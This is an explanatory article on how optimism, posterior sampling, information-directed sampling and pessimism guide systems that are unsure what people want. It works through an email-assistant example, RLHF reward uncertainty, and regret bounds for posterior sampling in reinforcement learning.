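# Optimism, posterior sampling and pessimism in systems unsure what people want

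## Four rules for acting when people's wishes are uncertain

Machines that act for people rarely know exactly what those people want. A music service guesses at tastes from past listening, a language model learns which answers people like from a limited set of comparisons, and a household robot follows instructions that don't cover most situations. Such a system has to choose among options whose value it can only estimate, and some of its estimates are much more certain than others. Statistics and machine learning offer four rules for choosing. Optimism means choosing the option with the best plausible outcome. Posterior sampling means trying each option in proportion to the chance that it is the best one. Information-directed sampling means accepting a somewhat worse result now in return for evidence about which option is best. Pessimism means choosing the option whose worst plausible outcome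 is least bad.

W. R. Thompson introduced posterior sampling in 1933 for assigning treatments in medical trials. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), the aim was to help the patients in the trial while learning which treatment was best. A system that is still learning what people want has the same two aims, and it too experiments on the people it serves.

### Wishes, evidence and luck

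For example, an assistant program might look after one person's email. Each week it can draft replies for the person to send, as it has done for months (action A), or send the replies itself, which it has never done (action C). Some people would love C and others would hate it.

Here $\theta$ stands for the person's wishes, and $r_\theta(a)$ is the reward of action $a$, a number for how good the outcome is, on average, for somebody with those wishes. The assistant cannot observe $\theta$, but it has a posterior, $p(\theta \mid H)$, the probability of each possible $\theta$ given the evidence $H$ so far. The evidence may consist of past behaviour, answers to questions, corrections or even a reward function that somebody wrote by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants,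 because designers write it with particular situations in mind and overlook others.

Uncertainty about $\theta$ is different from luck. Even if the person likes C in general, one week's replies may be received badly because a correspondent is touchy. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, model the two separately. Randomness in $\theta$ represents the decision-maker's ignorance about the system, and randomness that remains once $\theta$ is fixed is noise in individual outcomes.

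Evidence reduces the assistant's uncertainty about C's average value but not the weekly luck. Suppose that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the luck has a standard deviation of 1. One trial of C cuts the 0.8 to about 0.62, and a hundred trials cut it to about 0.10. The luck is as large in week 101 as in week 1, so only the uncertainty about the average gives the assistant a reason to explore.

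### Bandits, regret and the greedy choice

Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A player faces several arms, pulls one per round, and sees only what that arm pays. The usual yardstick is regret, the shortfall against somebody who knew the best arm from the start. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it over $T$ rounds as

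$$\text{Regret}(T) = T r^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t),$$

where $r^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $r(a_t)$ the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. Because the formula uses averages, a lucky or unlucky payout does not affect it. A system that doesn't know $\theta$ can't compute its own regret, but it can compute what it expects the regret of each action to be, given its posterior:

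$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_b r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big].$$

The simplest way to choose is the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest estimated value and ignores how firm the estimate is:

$$a_{\text{greedy}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(a)].$$

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, show how this goes wrong. Suppose a system chooses among three actions with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but initially expects 0.5 from each. If it happens to try the worst action first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises above 0.5. It then keeps choosing that action, its estimate settles near 0.7, and it never tries the other two.

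Adding some random experiments helps, but it wastes trials on actions that are almost certainly worse. In another of the tutorial's examples, a system has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes. It has tried action 3 only a handful of times and estimates its success rate at 0.4. Random experiments are split equally between actions 2 and 3, even though action 3 might be better than action 1 and action 2 almost certainly isn't.

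### One choice under each rule

In this example, the email assistant's posterior for the value of A is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05. For C, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The assistant can also learn about C without doing it, by drafting replies as usual for the week and asking whether the person would like it to send them. We call this option Ask, and assume that the answer reveals C's value exactly and that the interruption makes the week worth 0.05 less than a week of A.

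| Action | Mean | Two standard deviations below | Two standard deviations above | Chance of being best | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 65% | 0.19 |
| C | 0.30 | −1.30 | 1.90 | 35% | 0.49 |
| Ask | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0% | 0.24 |

The greedy choice is A. Somebody who knew the person's wishes would pick the better of A and C and get about 0.79 on average. Even A has an expected regret of 0.19, because C is better in 35% of cases, and in those cases by 0.54 on average.

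**Optimism.** An optimistic system computes an upper confidence bound for each action, the highest value that is still plausible, and takes the action with the highest bound. With a normal posterior of mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, this is

$$a_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_a \; \big[\mu(a) + k\,\sigma(a)\big].$$

With $k = 2$ the assistant chooses C, by 1.90 to 0.70. With $k$ below 0.4 it would choose A. Researchers often work from counts of past trials instead of a posterior. Chen and colleagues' version adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log(T^2/\delta)/N(a)}$ to an action's average result, where $N(a)$ is the number of times the system has tried it and $\delta$ sets how often the bound may fail. With $T = 1{,}000$ rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the bonus is about 5.8 after one trial and 0.58 after a hundred. The system therefore tries actions it has little data on, and the bonus shrinks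 as results come in.

**Posterior sampling.** Here the system draws one possibility from its posterior and acts as if it were true:

$$\hat\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H), \qquad a_{\text{PS}} = \arg\max_a \; r_{\hat\theta}(a).$$

Russo and Van Roy explain in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) that posterior sampling chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, and that the designer doesn't have to construct confidence bounds. The email assistant chooses C about 35% of the time and A otherwise. In the tutorial's example with the thousand trials, the probabilities are 0.82 for action 1, practically zero for action 2 and 0.18 for action 3, so the system experiments where the results might change its choice.

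The system must draw a plausible average value for each action. Russo and colleagues warn against drawing a plausible single outcome instead, which would add the randomness of individual outcomes to the choice. If action 1 has a success rate of 0.6 and action 2 has a rate of 0.4, the drawn outcomes would show action 2 succeeding and action 1 failing in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of rounds. The system would therefore keep choosing the worse action in some rounds, however much it learned.

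**Information-directed sampling.** This rule puts a price on information. Let $g(a)$ be the information that the system expects to gain about which action is best if it chooses $a$. The unit is the bit, and a question with two equally likely answers holds one bit of uncertainty. The system then picks the probabilities $\pi$ with which to choose each action so as to minimise

$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

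the squared expected regret per bit. Because of the square, an action with twice the regret has to bring four times the information to be worth as much.

In the email example, the uncertainty about whether A or C is better is about 0.94 bits. Learning C's value removes about 0.88 bits, and a little uncertainty remains because A's value is also slightly uncertain. If a week of C reveals the same thing as asking, the ratio is 0.24² / 0.88, or about 0.07, for Ask, and 0.49² / 0.88, or about 0.28, for C. The ratio for A is huge, since another week of A reveals almost nothing about C. Ask has the lowest ratio of the three. The rule also allows mixtures of actions, but no mixture does better here, so the assistant asks.

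**Pessimism.** A pessimistic system takes the action whose lower confidence bound is highest:

$$a_{\text{pess}} = \arg\max_a \; \big[\mu(a) - k\,\sigma(a)\big].$$

The assistant chooses A, by 0.50 to −1.30, and would for any $k$, since A has both the higher mean and the smaller spread. The count-based version in Chen and colleagues subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows, where the optimistic version adds a bonus. If $k$ is zero, both rules reduce to the greedy choice, as *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) notes for the pessimistic version.

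### Learning by acting and learning by asking

Only one of these rules leads the assistant to ask, although asking loses 0.05 and trying C loses 0.30 relative to A. For optimism and posterior sampling, the failure to ask does not depend on these particular numbers.

Posterior sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best. Ask is worth 0.05 less than A whatever the person wants, so it is never best and the assistant never chooses it. Optimism also rules out any action that is never best, provided the system takes all its upper bounds from the same set of plausible wishes $\theta$. Under the wishes that give such an action its highest value, another action is worth more, so that other action has a higher upper bound.

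Russo and Van Roy's 2017 paper gives an example in which optimism and posterior sampling lose reward by ignoring an informative action. One of $K$ ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, and all are equally likely to be the good one. An extra action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good action. That is at most a half, so the extra action is never best, but its reward reveals which action is good. Optimism and posterior sampling never take it and try the ordinary actions one at a time, failing 49.5 times on average when $K = 100$. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action once, gives up less than 1 in reward, and chooses the good action from then on.

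Greedy and pessimistic systems would also take the extra action here, but only for its reward, and they would learn the answer by luck. With $K = 100$, the action yields a reward of about 0.026 on average, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary action, and the reward is always positive. In the email example, asking the question yields slightly less reward than A, so these systems never ask.

Another of Russo and Van Roy's examples is closer to the problem of learning what people want. A shop recommends $m$ products at a time to a customer who is one of $n$ types, and each product suits one type. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would recommend only products for that type. Optimism and posterior sampling therefore offer only uniform lists, which test one type per round. Information-directed sampling offers a list of products for $m$ different types. This mixed list isn't the best one for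 any customer, but when preferences are strong, the customer's pick and review show whether any of the $m$ types was right, so the shop learns about $m$ times faster without asking a direct question.

A system that values information can also seek too much of it. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer a list of products of any length. The best action is to show everything and let the customer choose, which requires no knowledge of the customer. A system that values any information about $\theta$ will still keep offering shorter, worse lists to learn the customer's complete ranking. Information-directed sampling avoids this because $g$ counts only information about which action is best. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly criticizes assistants that score questions by the amount of information in the answer, because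 a question can score highly even when the answer makes no difference to the task.

That paper's own method, REVOIR, uses the value of information, a standard quantity in decision theory. This is how much the system expects an answer to improve its reward, which it then weighs against the penalty for asking. Without an answer, the email assistant would choose A each week and get 0.60. With an answer, it would choose C whenever C is better and get 0.79 on average. The answer is therefore worth 0.19 in every later week, and the penalty for asking is 0.05, incurred once.

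Real questions are less convenient than this one. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same idea to agents built on language models. In its flight-booking example, an agent that asks about every preference annoys the user, while one that books without asking may get it badly wrong. People may also not know how they would feel about something they have never tried, so their answer may be less informative than a trial. In the email example, information-directed sampling still favours asking outright as long as the answer gives at least about a third of the information that a week of C would.

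Acting can also be the better way to ask. *Rational Clarification* points out that an assistant may do best to act on a request directly if the user can easily correct it afterwards. Suppose the person notices bad replies quickly, and can always repair matters enough that a week of C is worth at least 0.3. The average value of trying C then rises from 0.30 to 0.62, slightly above A, and the assistant learns C's value as well. There is no longer any reason to ask first. How much the assistant should prefer a question to a trial therefore depends heavily on what correction costs, and on whether the person notices in time. (An agent that defers to a mentor goes a step further than asking and lets somebody else choose the action.)

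### The chance of harm in the first round

Regret averages good and bad surprises together, but the person whose email it is may care more about the chance that the assistant sends something that does real damage. If real damage means a value below −0.5, C has a 16% chance of causing it, because that threshold is one standard deviation below C's mean. When C does cause real damage, its value averages about −0.92. For A and Ask, the probability of real damage is practically zero.

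| Rule | First choice | Chance of a value below −0.5 in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | about 0 |
| Optimism | C | 16% |
| Posterior sampling | C with probability 35%, otherwise A | 6% |
| Information-directed sampling | Ask | about 0 |
| Pessimism | A | about 0 |

The 6% is the 35% chance of choosing C multiplied by the 16% chance that C is harmful. We can multiply them because the random draw uses no information about the person beyond what is already in the posterior. The first week's risk is nearly three times lower than under optimism, but mostly because posterior sampling delays the experiment. The assistant learns nothing about C from a week of A, so the chance of choosing C is 35% again the next week. After five weeks, there is an 89% chance that it has tried C at least once and a 14% chance that it has done the damage. The delay is useful mainly if somebody is likely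 to supply better evidence in the meantime.

Information-directed sampling is not cautious by nature either. Without the option of asking, it chooses C with a probability of about 64%, well above the figure for posterior sampling, because C is then the only source of information. This raises the chance of harm in the first week to about 10%, so the zero in the table depends entirely on being able to ask the person with little trouble. Pessimism avoids that harm without asking, but a pessimistic assistant never finds out about C. If this person is among the 35% who would prefer C, they lose a little every week, and neither they nor the assistant can notice.

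### Why one decision needs only the average

It may seem that a system unsure of people's wishes would behave more carefully simply because it is unsure. If it maximises expected reward and has a single decision to make, it won't. The expected reward of an action is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(a)] = \int p(\theta \mid H)\, r_\theta(a)\, d\theta = \bar r(a),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of all the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Once the system has computed $\bar r$, the posterior plays no further part. The system acts exactly like one that is certain that $\bar r$ is the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note this in explaining their own method: planning for expected reward would throw away the uncertainty they had worked to obtain.

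The email assistant in its last week of service would therefore prefer A to C by 0.30 whether C's standard deviation were 0.8 or 0.01. The 16% chance of damage affects the choice only through C's mean of 0.3, where the chance of an equally large pleasant surprise cancels it out.

Uncertainty can still affect the choice in two ways, and the first is through later decisions. Suppose that the assistant learns C's value in the first week, by trying C or by asking, and then always takes the better action. With one week left, A is worth 0.60, asking 0.55 and trying C 0.30. With two weeks left, the totals are 1.20 for staying with A, 1.34 for asking first and 1.09 for trying C first. With three weeks left, they are 1.80, 2.13 and 1.88, so even trying C first is better than staying with A. This follows from maximising expected reward, without any added preference for novelty. Optimism, posterior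 sampling and information-directed sampling approximate this kind of planning, which usually takes too much computation to carry out exactly. However, they ignore how much time remains. In the last week, an assistant following information-directed sampling would still give up 0.05 of reward for an answer it could never use, and one following optimism would still try C.

The other way is aversion to risk, where the system gives bad possibilities more weight than their probabilities alone would. Pessimism does this, as does planning for the worst case over plausible rewards, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose. The extra weight needs some justification, because reward here already measures how good or bad an outcome is for the person. A disaster that matters ten times as much should already have a number ten times as large, and penalising it again counts it twice. One possible reply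 is that nobody should trust the posterior that much. If the numbers for rare disasters are guesses, or the designer never thought of some of them, the computed mean may be too high exactly where the system knows least. The case for pessimism in a single decision depends largely on how convincing one finds this reply.

The point bears directly on how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices. In the usual version, which Chen and colleagues set out, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

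$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. The developers fit $r$ to the comparisons, and then train the language model, written as a policy $\pi$ that gives each answer a probability, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. A larger $\beta$ penalises this movement more heavily. The policy that maximises the whole expression multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so the probabilities sum to one.

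The penalty makes the trained model more conservative about answers that are unusual for the reference model, but it doesn't account for how well anybody knows an answer's reward. Chen and colleagues call this omission a major caveat of the standard method. Suppose the two possible answers, A and C, have rewards of 0.6 and 0.3, the reference model gives C 10% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.3. The trained model then gives C about 4% of the time, whether the standard deviation of C's reward is 0.8 or 0.01.

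## Learning by trial when mistakes can be undone

The email assistant made one choice each week, and that choice didn't change its options for the next week. Most tasks take many steps, and each step changes what the system can do next. A household robot has to clear the kitchen table before wiping it, and it may find out only at the end whether the owner likes the result. Exploration is harder in such tasks because the thing worth discovering may be many steps away from anything the system has tried.

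In the most studied version of this problem, the world returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps, so a mistake affects at most one attempt. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) compared optimism with posterior sampling under these conditions. Posterior sampling learned much faster, which they attribute to how optimistic algorithms add up many separate uncertainties.

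### Planning for a world the system does not know

Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has $S$ states and $A$ actions. For each state and action, it specifies an average reward and the probability of moving to each next state. An episode lasts $H$ steps, after which the system starts again. A policy $\mu$ assigns an action to every state at every step, and $V_\mu^M$ is the average total reward from following $\mu$ for one episode in the MDP $M$.

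If the system knew the true MDP $M^*$, it could compute the best policy $\mu^*$ by working backwards from the last step. Instead it has a posterior over possible MDPs, or "worlds", which covers both what people like (the rewards) and how things respond to its actions (the transitions). Its regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_{\mu^*}^{M^*} - V_{\mu_k}^{M^*}\big),$$

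where $\mu_k$ is the policy it follows in episode $k$. Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity over all the worlds that the prior (the system's probabilities before any evidence) allows, weighted by those probabilities.

Malcolm Strens proposed posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) in 2000. It differs from a standard optimistic algorithm only in how it arrives at $\mu_k$:

| Stage | Posterior sampling | Optimism |
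|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | Draw one world $M_k$ from the posterior | Build a confidence set $\mathcal{M}_k$ of all worlds that are still plausible |
| Planning | Find the policy with the highest $V_\mu^{M_k}$ | Search all policies and all worlds in $\mathcal{M}_k$ for the pair with the highest $V_\mu^{M}$ |
| Acting | Follow the policy for $H$ steps | Follow the policy for $H$ steps |
| Afterwards | Update the posterior | Update the confidence set |

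Posterior sampling can reach distant rewards because it keeps the same sampled world for the whole episode. Suppose the only reward lies 20 steps to the right, and the system does not yet know which direction is better. If it drew a new world at every step, and half of those worlds had the reward on the right, it would reach the reward in about one episode in a million. If it draws only once, and that world has the reward on the right, it will walk all the way there.

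### Regret in simulated rivers and chains

An early comparison used a small test problem called RiverSwim, which has six states in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always works and leads to a small reward. Swimming right often fails, but a much larger reward waits at that end. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, ran PSRL against UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm, on RiverSwim and on random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions. They ran 20 simulations of each and computed the total regret over 10,000 steps:

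| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, reset every 20 steps | 68.8 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random worlds, reset every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random worlds, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The same paper gave the first regret bound for PSRL. Over $T = KH$ steps, Bayesian regret grows no faster than $HS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Osband and Van Roy improved the bound to $H\sqrt{SAT}$, which is ten times smaller when there are 100 states. They conjectured that the true rate is $\sqrt{HSAT}$ and that no algorithm can do better.

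These formulas describe how regret grows but are a poor guide to its size. With the constants and logarithms from Osband and Van Roy's proof, the improved bound for a problem of RiverSwim's size is about 250,000, while PSRL's actual regret was 68.8. Their own experiment therefore tested growth, using chains of $N$ states with episodes of $N$ steps, in which only going right at every step earns anything on average. An algorithm that explores badly needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to discover this. They ran chains of 2 to 100 states, with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes each, and measured how long each algorithm took to reduce its average regret per episode to 0.1.

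According to the three formulas above, learning time should grow as $N^5$ for UCRL2, $N^4$ for a cruder sampling method called Gaussian PSRL, and $N^3$ for PSRL. Doubling the chain's length would multiply the learning time by 32, 16 and 8, respectively. The measured growth matched these predictions almost exactly, and both sampling methods found the best policy with every seed at every length. Osband and Van Roy had chosen the chains to be as difficult as possible, so the result was not due to a prior that happened to fit.

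UCRL2's designers made its confidence sets wide because a proof required it. To test whether this width explained UCRL2's worse results in the comparison, Osband and Van Roy shrank the sets to as little as a hundredth of their size. This sometimes helped, but learning time still grew at the same rate with the length of the chain, and with the most aggressive settings some runs never settled on a good policy. A more serious limitation of the comparison is that all its worlds are small enough to list state by state. Osband and Van Roy acknowledge that this is not a reasonable model of most problems of interest.

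### How separate doses of optimism add up

Suppose a policy's value is the sum of 100 unknown quantities, and the system's uncertainty about each is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel. The standard deviation of the total is only $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$.

An optimistic algorithm that raises each of the 100 estimates by one standard deviation adds $100 \times 0.1 = 10$ to the total. Each adjustment is modest, but together they put the total ten standard deviations above its estimate. For a normal distribution, the chance that the true total is that high is less than 1 in $10^{22}$. Posterior sampling draws some quantities high and others low, so its total is usually within 1 or 2 of the estimate.

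Too much optimism slows learning. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a bonus that is ten times too large needs a hundred times as much data to shrink to the right size. Until then, the system keeps returning to policies that the evidence has already shown are very unlikely to be the best. The same effect appears in the regret bounds. The bound on the number of steps before average regret falls below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for UCRL2 and to $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ for PSRL, so with 100 states it is a hundred times larger for UCRL2.

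Osband and Van Roy showed the effect in a world with no decisions. From the starting state, the system moves at random to one of $2N$ states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half 0, so the expected reward is 0.5. After 1,000 episodes, a plain average of the results would be close to that. UCRL2's optimistic estimate was far too high and got worse as $N$ grew, even when the algorithm was given the transition probabilities and had to learn only the rewards, while PSRL's estimates stayed stable.

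An optimistic algorithm could avoid this by being optimistic about the total, which adds 1 in the example above, where separate optimism adds 10. But it would then have to search a set of worlds in which all the quantities are linked. In related bandit problems this search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Posterior sampling only has to solve one fully specified world. Osband and Van Roy therefore argued that any optimistic algorithm that learned as efficiently would probably be too slow to run.

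This part of their case now looks too strong, because the argument about adding up still applies to algorithms like UCRL2 but not to optimism in general. UCBVI, another optimistic algorithm, works backwards through the episode and adds a bonus to each estimated value instead of searching a set of worlds. It achieves the best possible worst-case growth rate.

The arithmetic also assumes that the errors are independent. If a robot has misunderstood one instruction that affects all 100 steps, all 100 estimates are wrong in the same direction. The standard deviation of the total is then 10, so adding 10 is an ordinary amount of optimism. Posterior sampling accounts for this if its posterior includes the shared cause. If the posterior treats the errors as independent, the sampled totals vary by about 1 instead of 10, and the system explores too little. Errors about what people want seem especially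 likely to have shared causes.

### Borrowing the proofs of optimistic algorithms

Theorists had studied optimistic algorithms for decades before they had much to say about posterior sampling. Russo and Van Roy, in their 2013 paper, found a way to reuse that work. In the notation for bandits, let $U_t(a)$ be an upper confidence bound for action $a$ in round $t$, $A_t$ the action that the system takes, and $A^*$ the best action. An optimistic system takes the action with the highest bound, so $U_t(A_t)$ is at least $U_t(A^*)$. Its regret is therefore at most

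$$\big[U_t(A_t) - r_\theta(A_t)\big] + \big[r_\theta(A^*) - U_t(A^*)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the bound overestimates the chosen action's value, and it shrinks as the system gathers data. The second is zero or negative whenever the bound on the best action holds.

This argument does not apply directly to posterior sampling, which does not take the action with the highest bound. But posterior sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given the evidence so far. $A_t$ and $A^*$ therefore have the same probability distribution, so $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same average, and the expected regret is the sum of the two brackets' averages. In the email example, the upper bounds were 0.70 for drafting replies (A) and 1.90 for sending them (C), and their probabilities of being best were 65% and 35%. The average bound is 1.12 for both the chosen action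 and the best one. The two brackets average 0.625 and −0.33, so the expected regret in the first week is 0.295.

The system never computes $U_t$, which appears only in the proof, so the equation holds for any choice of bounds, including better ones than any yet devised. An optimistic algorithm, by contrast, performs only as well as the bounds its designers gave it. For $n$ actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy show that the Bayesian regret is at most $2n + 4\sqrt{nT(2 + 6\log T)}$ when there are more rounds than actions.

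Osband and Van Roy apply the same idea to whole worlds, since the sampled world $M_k$ and the true world $M^*$ also have the same distribution given the evidence. Suppose an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound $f$ that holds in every world with probability $1-\delta$ and follows from confidence sets in the usual way. If $\delta = 1/T$, the Bayesian regret of PSRL is then at most $2f + 2$.

### Regret as the price of information

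Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, gave a second proof that uses no confidence bounds. It relies on the information ratio, which is the squared expected regret per unit of information gained about the best action. They first used this ratio to analyse posterior sampling, and later designed information-directed sampling to minimise it.

Let $\Gamma_t$ be the ratio in round $t$ and $I_t$ the information that the system expects to gain in that round. By definition, the expected regret of the round is $\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$. A system can't learn more about which action is best than it was uncertain about at the start, so the gains over all rounds add up to at most the initial uncertainty, the entropy $\mathcal{H}(A^*)$. If the ratio never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, regret is highest when the system gains this information in equal small amounts over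 all $T$ rounds, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, \mathcal{H}(A^*)\, T}.$$

For posterior sampling with $n$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most $n/2$, with information measured in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). With ten actions that are equally likely to be best and a million rounds, the bound is about 3,400, compared with about 117,000 from the formula in the previous proof. If the system starts out justifiably 99% sure which action is best, the new bound falls to about 620, while the older formula does not depend on such knowledge.

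The ratio is smaller when one action reveals something about others. If the reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, the ratio is at most $d/2$, however many actions there are. For a shop with 1,000 products that differ in five features, the ratio is therefore at most 2.5, compared with the general bound of 500.

Russo and Van Roy point out in their 2017 paper that the inequality holds for any way of choosing actions, so a rule with a lower ratio gets a better guarantee. In their example, exactly one of $d$ features has value, and an action may combine several features. Posterior sampling tests one feature at a time, as it did with customer types, while information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining features at once. With 1,024 features, information-directed sampling finds the right one in 10 rounds. In the first round, the ratio is about 129 for posterior sampling and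 about 1.4 for information-directed sampling.

### When the prior is wrong or the case is unusual

All these guarantees assume that the true world is drawn from the system's prior. Russo and Van Roy's 2013 paper bounds the effect of a wrong prior. Regret can grow by at most the largest factor by which the prior understates the probability of any possibility. If 20% of users want something to which the designer gave a probability of 1%, the bound is 20 times larger. If the designer gave it a probability of zero, there is no bound. Osband and colleagues show that average regret per step still tends to zero if the true world belongs to a group with any positive prior probability, but this can take very long. Osband and Van Roy varied the strength of the prior over several orders of magnitude on a ten-state chain and found PSRL robust, except that some runs failed under a setting that made the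 system update its beliefs about rewards too quickly.

Even when the prior is correct, an average can hide rare disasters. If one world in a thousand leads to a regret of 10,000, it adds only 10 to the Bayesian regret. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, notes that, in general, bounds on Bayesian regret allow hard cases in which the algorithm learns badly. A guarantee about the average user therefore offers little protection to someone with unusual tastes. Russo and Van Roy suggest giving the worst cases more weight in the prior when good worst-case performance matters, but this requires knowing which cases those are.

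Some sampling methods also have worst-case guarantees, which hold in every world of a given class rather than on average over a prior. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) proved a worst-case bound of $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ for an algorithm that samples the long-run value of each action directly from a posterior. The best optimistic algorithm of the same type has a bound of $H\sqrt{SAT}$, which is smaller by a factor of $H$ and matches the theoretical limit. In their preliminary simulations, however, a simplified version of the sampling method did better than an older optimistic algorithm.

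### The 2026 results, with and without added optimism

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled much of what Osband and Van Roy had left open by proving that unmodified PSRL has a Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for any prior, even one in which all rewards and transitions depend on each other. Earlier proofs of comparable strength required them to be independent. The rate is "minimax optimal" for worlds whose rules may change from one step of the episode to the next, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate for the hardest prior. For worlds with fixed rules, the subject of Osband and Van Roy's conjecture, the same formula is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ above the best possible rate.

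The bound has a second term of order $S^2AH^2$, which grows with the number of episodes only through logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, this term is the larger of the two for roughly the first 40 million episodes, even ignoring logarithms and constants. The theorem is therefore informative about the long run, but we learn little from it about the early episodes, when the system knows least.

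The guarantee for any prior also requires the system to use the prior that the world was drawn from, so it doesn't cover every possible world. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, wrote a month later that nobody had a worst-case bound for plain PSRL. Only variants with added optimism had reached the minimax rate in the worst case.

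With plain sampling, a single draw may underestimate the best policy, and the system may then pass it over many times. If each draw has a 10% chance of being optimistic enough about that policy, 44 independent draws all fail only about 1% of the time. *OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, 2026) applies this idea to problems where an episode ends only when the system reaches a goal and every step may carry a penalty. For each state and action, the algorithm draws several possible sets of transition probabilities and plans with the most favourable. It also widens the posterior and adds an imaginary, very attractive state to the model. With high probability, its regret then grows at the minimax rate, whereas the bound for the earlier sampling method was larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

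So far, the added optimism has affected the proofs more than measured performance. In Osband and Van Roy's chains, drawing several worlds and using the most favourable values gave almost the same results as drawing one, but took more computation. Xu and colleagues describe their algorithm as competitive with the plain version in simulations. A designer who needs guarantees about the worst case may still want the added optimism.

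Boone and colleagues use a variant of posterior sampling that draws a world only to decide whether to explore. If the best policy for the drawn world is also best according to the data so far, the system follows it. Otherwise, the system spends the episode following an exploration policy that the designer fixed in advance. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, at a rate that depends on how much the exploration policy loses and how much it reveals.

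The designer can decide how the system explores, but the theorem requires an exploration policy that has some chance of trying every action in every state it can reach. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a gentle policy that never touches the knives, which a designer might choose for safety.

### Who pays for the exploration

Regret adds up losses over all episodes, so a larger loss in one episode can be offset by smaller losses in others. Suppose one system loses 5 in each of its first 100 episodes and then finds the best policy, while another loses 0.1 in each of 10,000 episodes and never finds it. Their regrets are 500 and 1,000, so the first system counts as better. That ranking may well be right if both systems serve the same person throughout. But if each episode serves a different person, the first system's losses all fall on the first hundred people, and only later people benefit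 from what it learned.

Low long-run regret usually requires the people served first to bear losses that benefit those served later. When regret grows with the square root of the number of people served, the first 1% bear 10% of the total and the first quarter bear half. Logarithmic growth, which theorists prefer, concentrates the losses even more. Out of a million people, the first thousand bear about half. Total regret also doesn't show whether a thousand people lost 0.1 each or one person lost 100.

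Models with resets also leave out some of the harm that mistakes do. In most of them, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the system can lose at most $H$ in an episode, and the next episode begins as if nothing had happened. That is reasonable for a simulated river. The robot's owner can put the cups back on the right shelf overnight, but will still remember what the robot did, and some damage lasts (environments with permanent mistakes need different methods). In these models, the system also sees a reward for what it has done. Where the reward is somebody's satisfaction, that person has to notice the result and report it, or the system learns nothing from the mistake.

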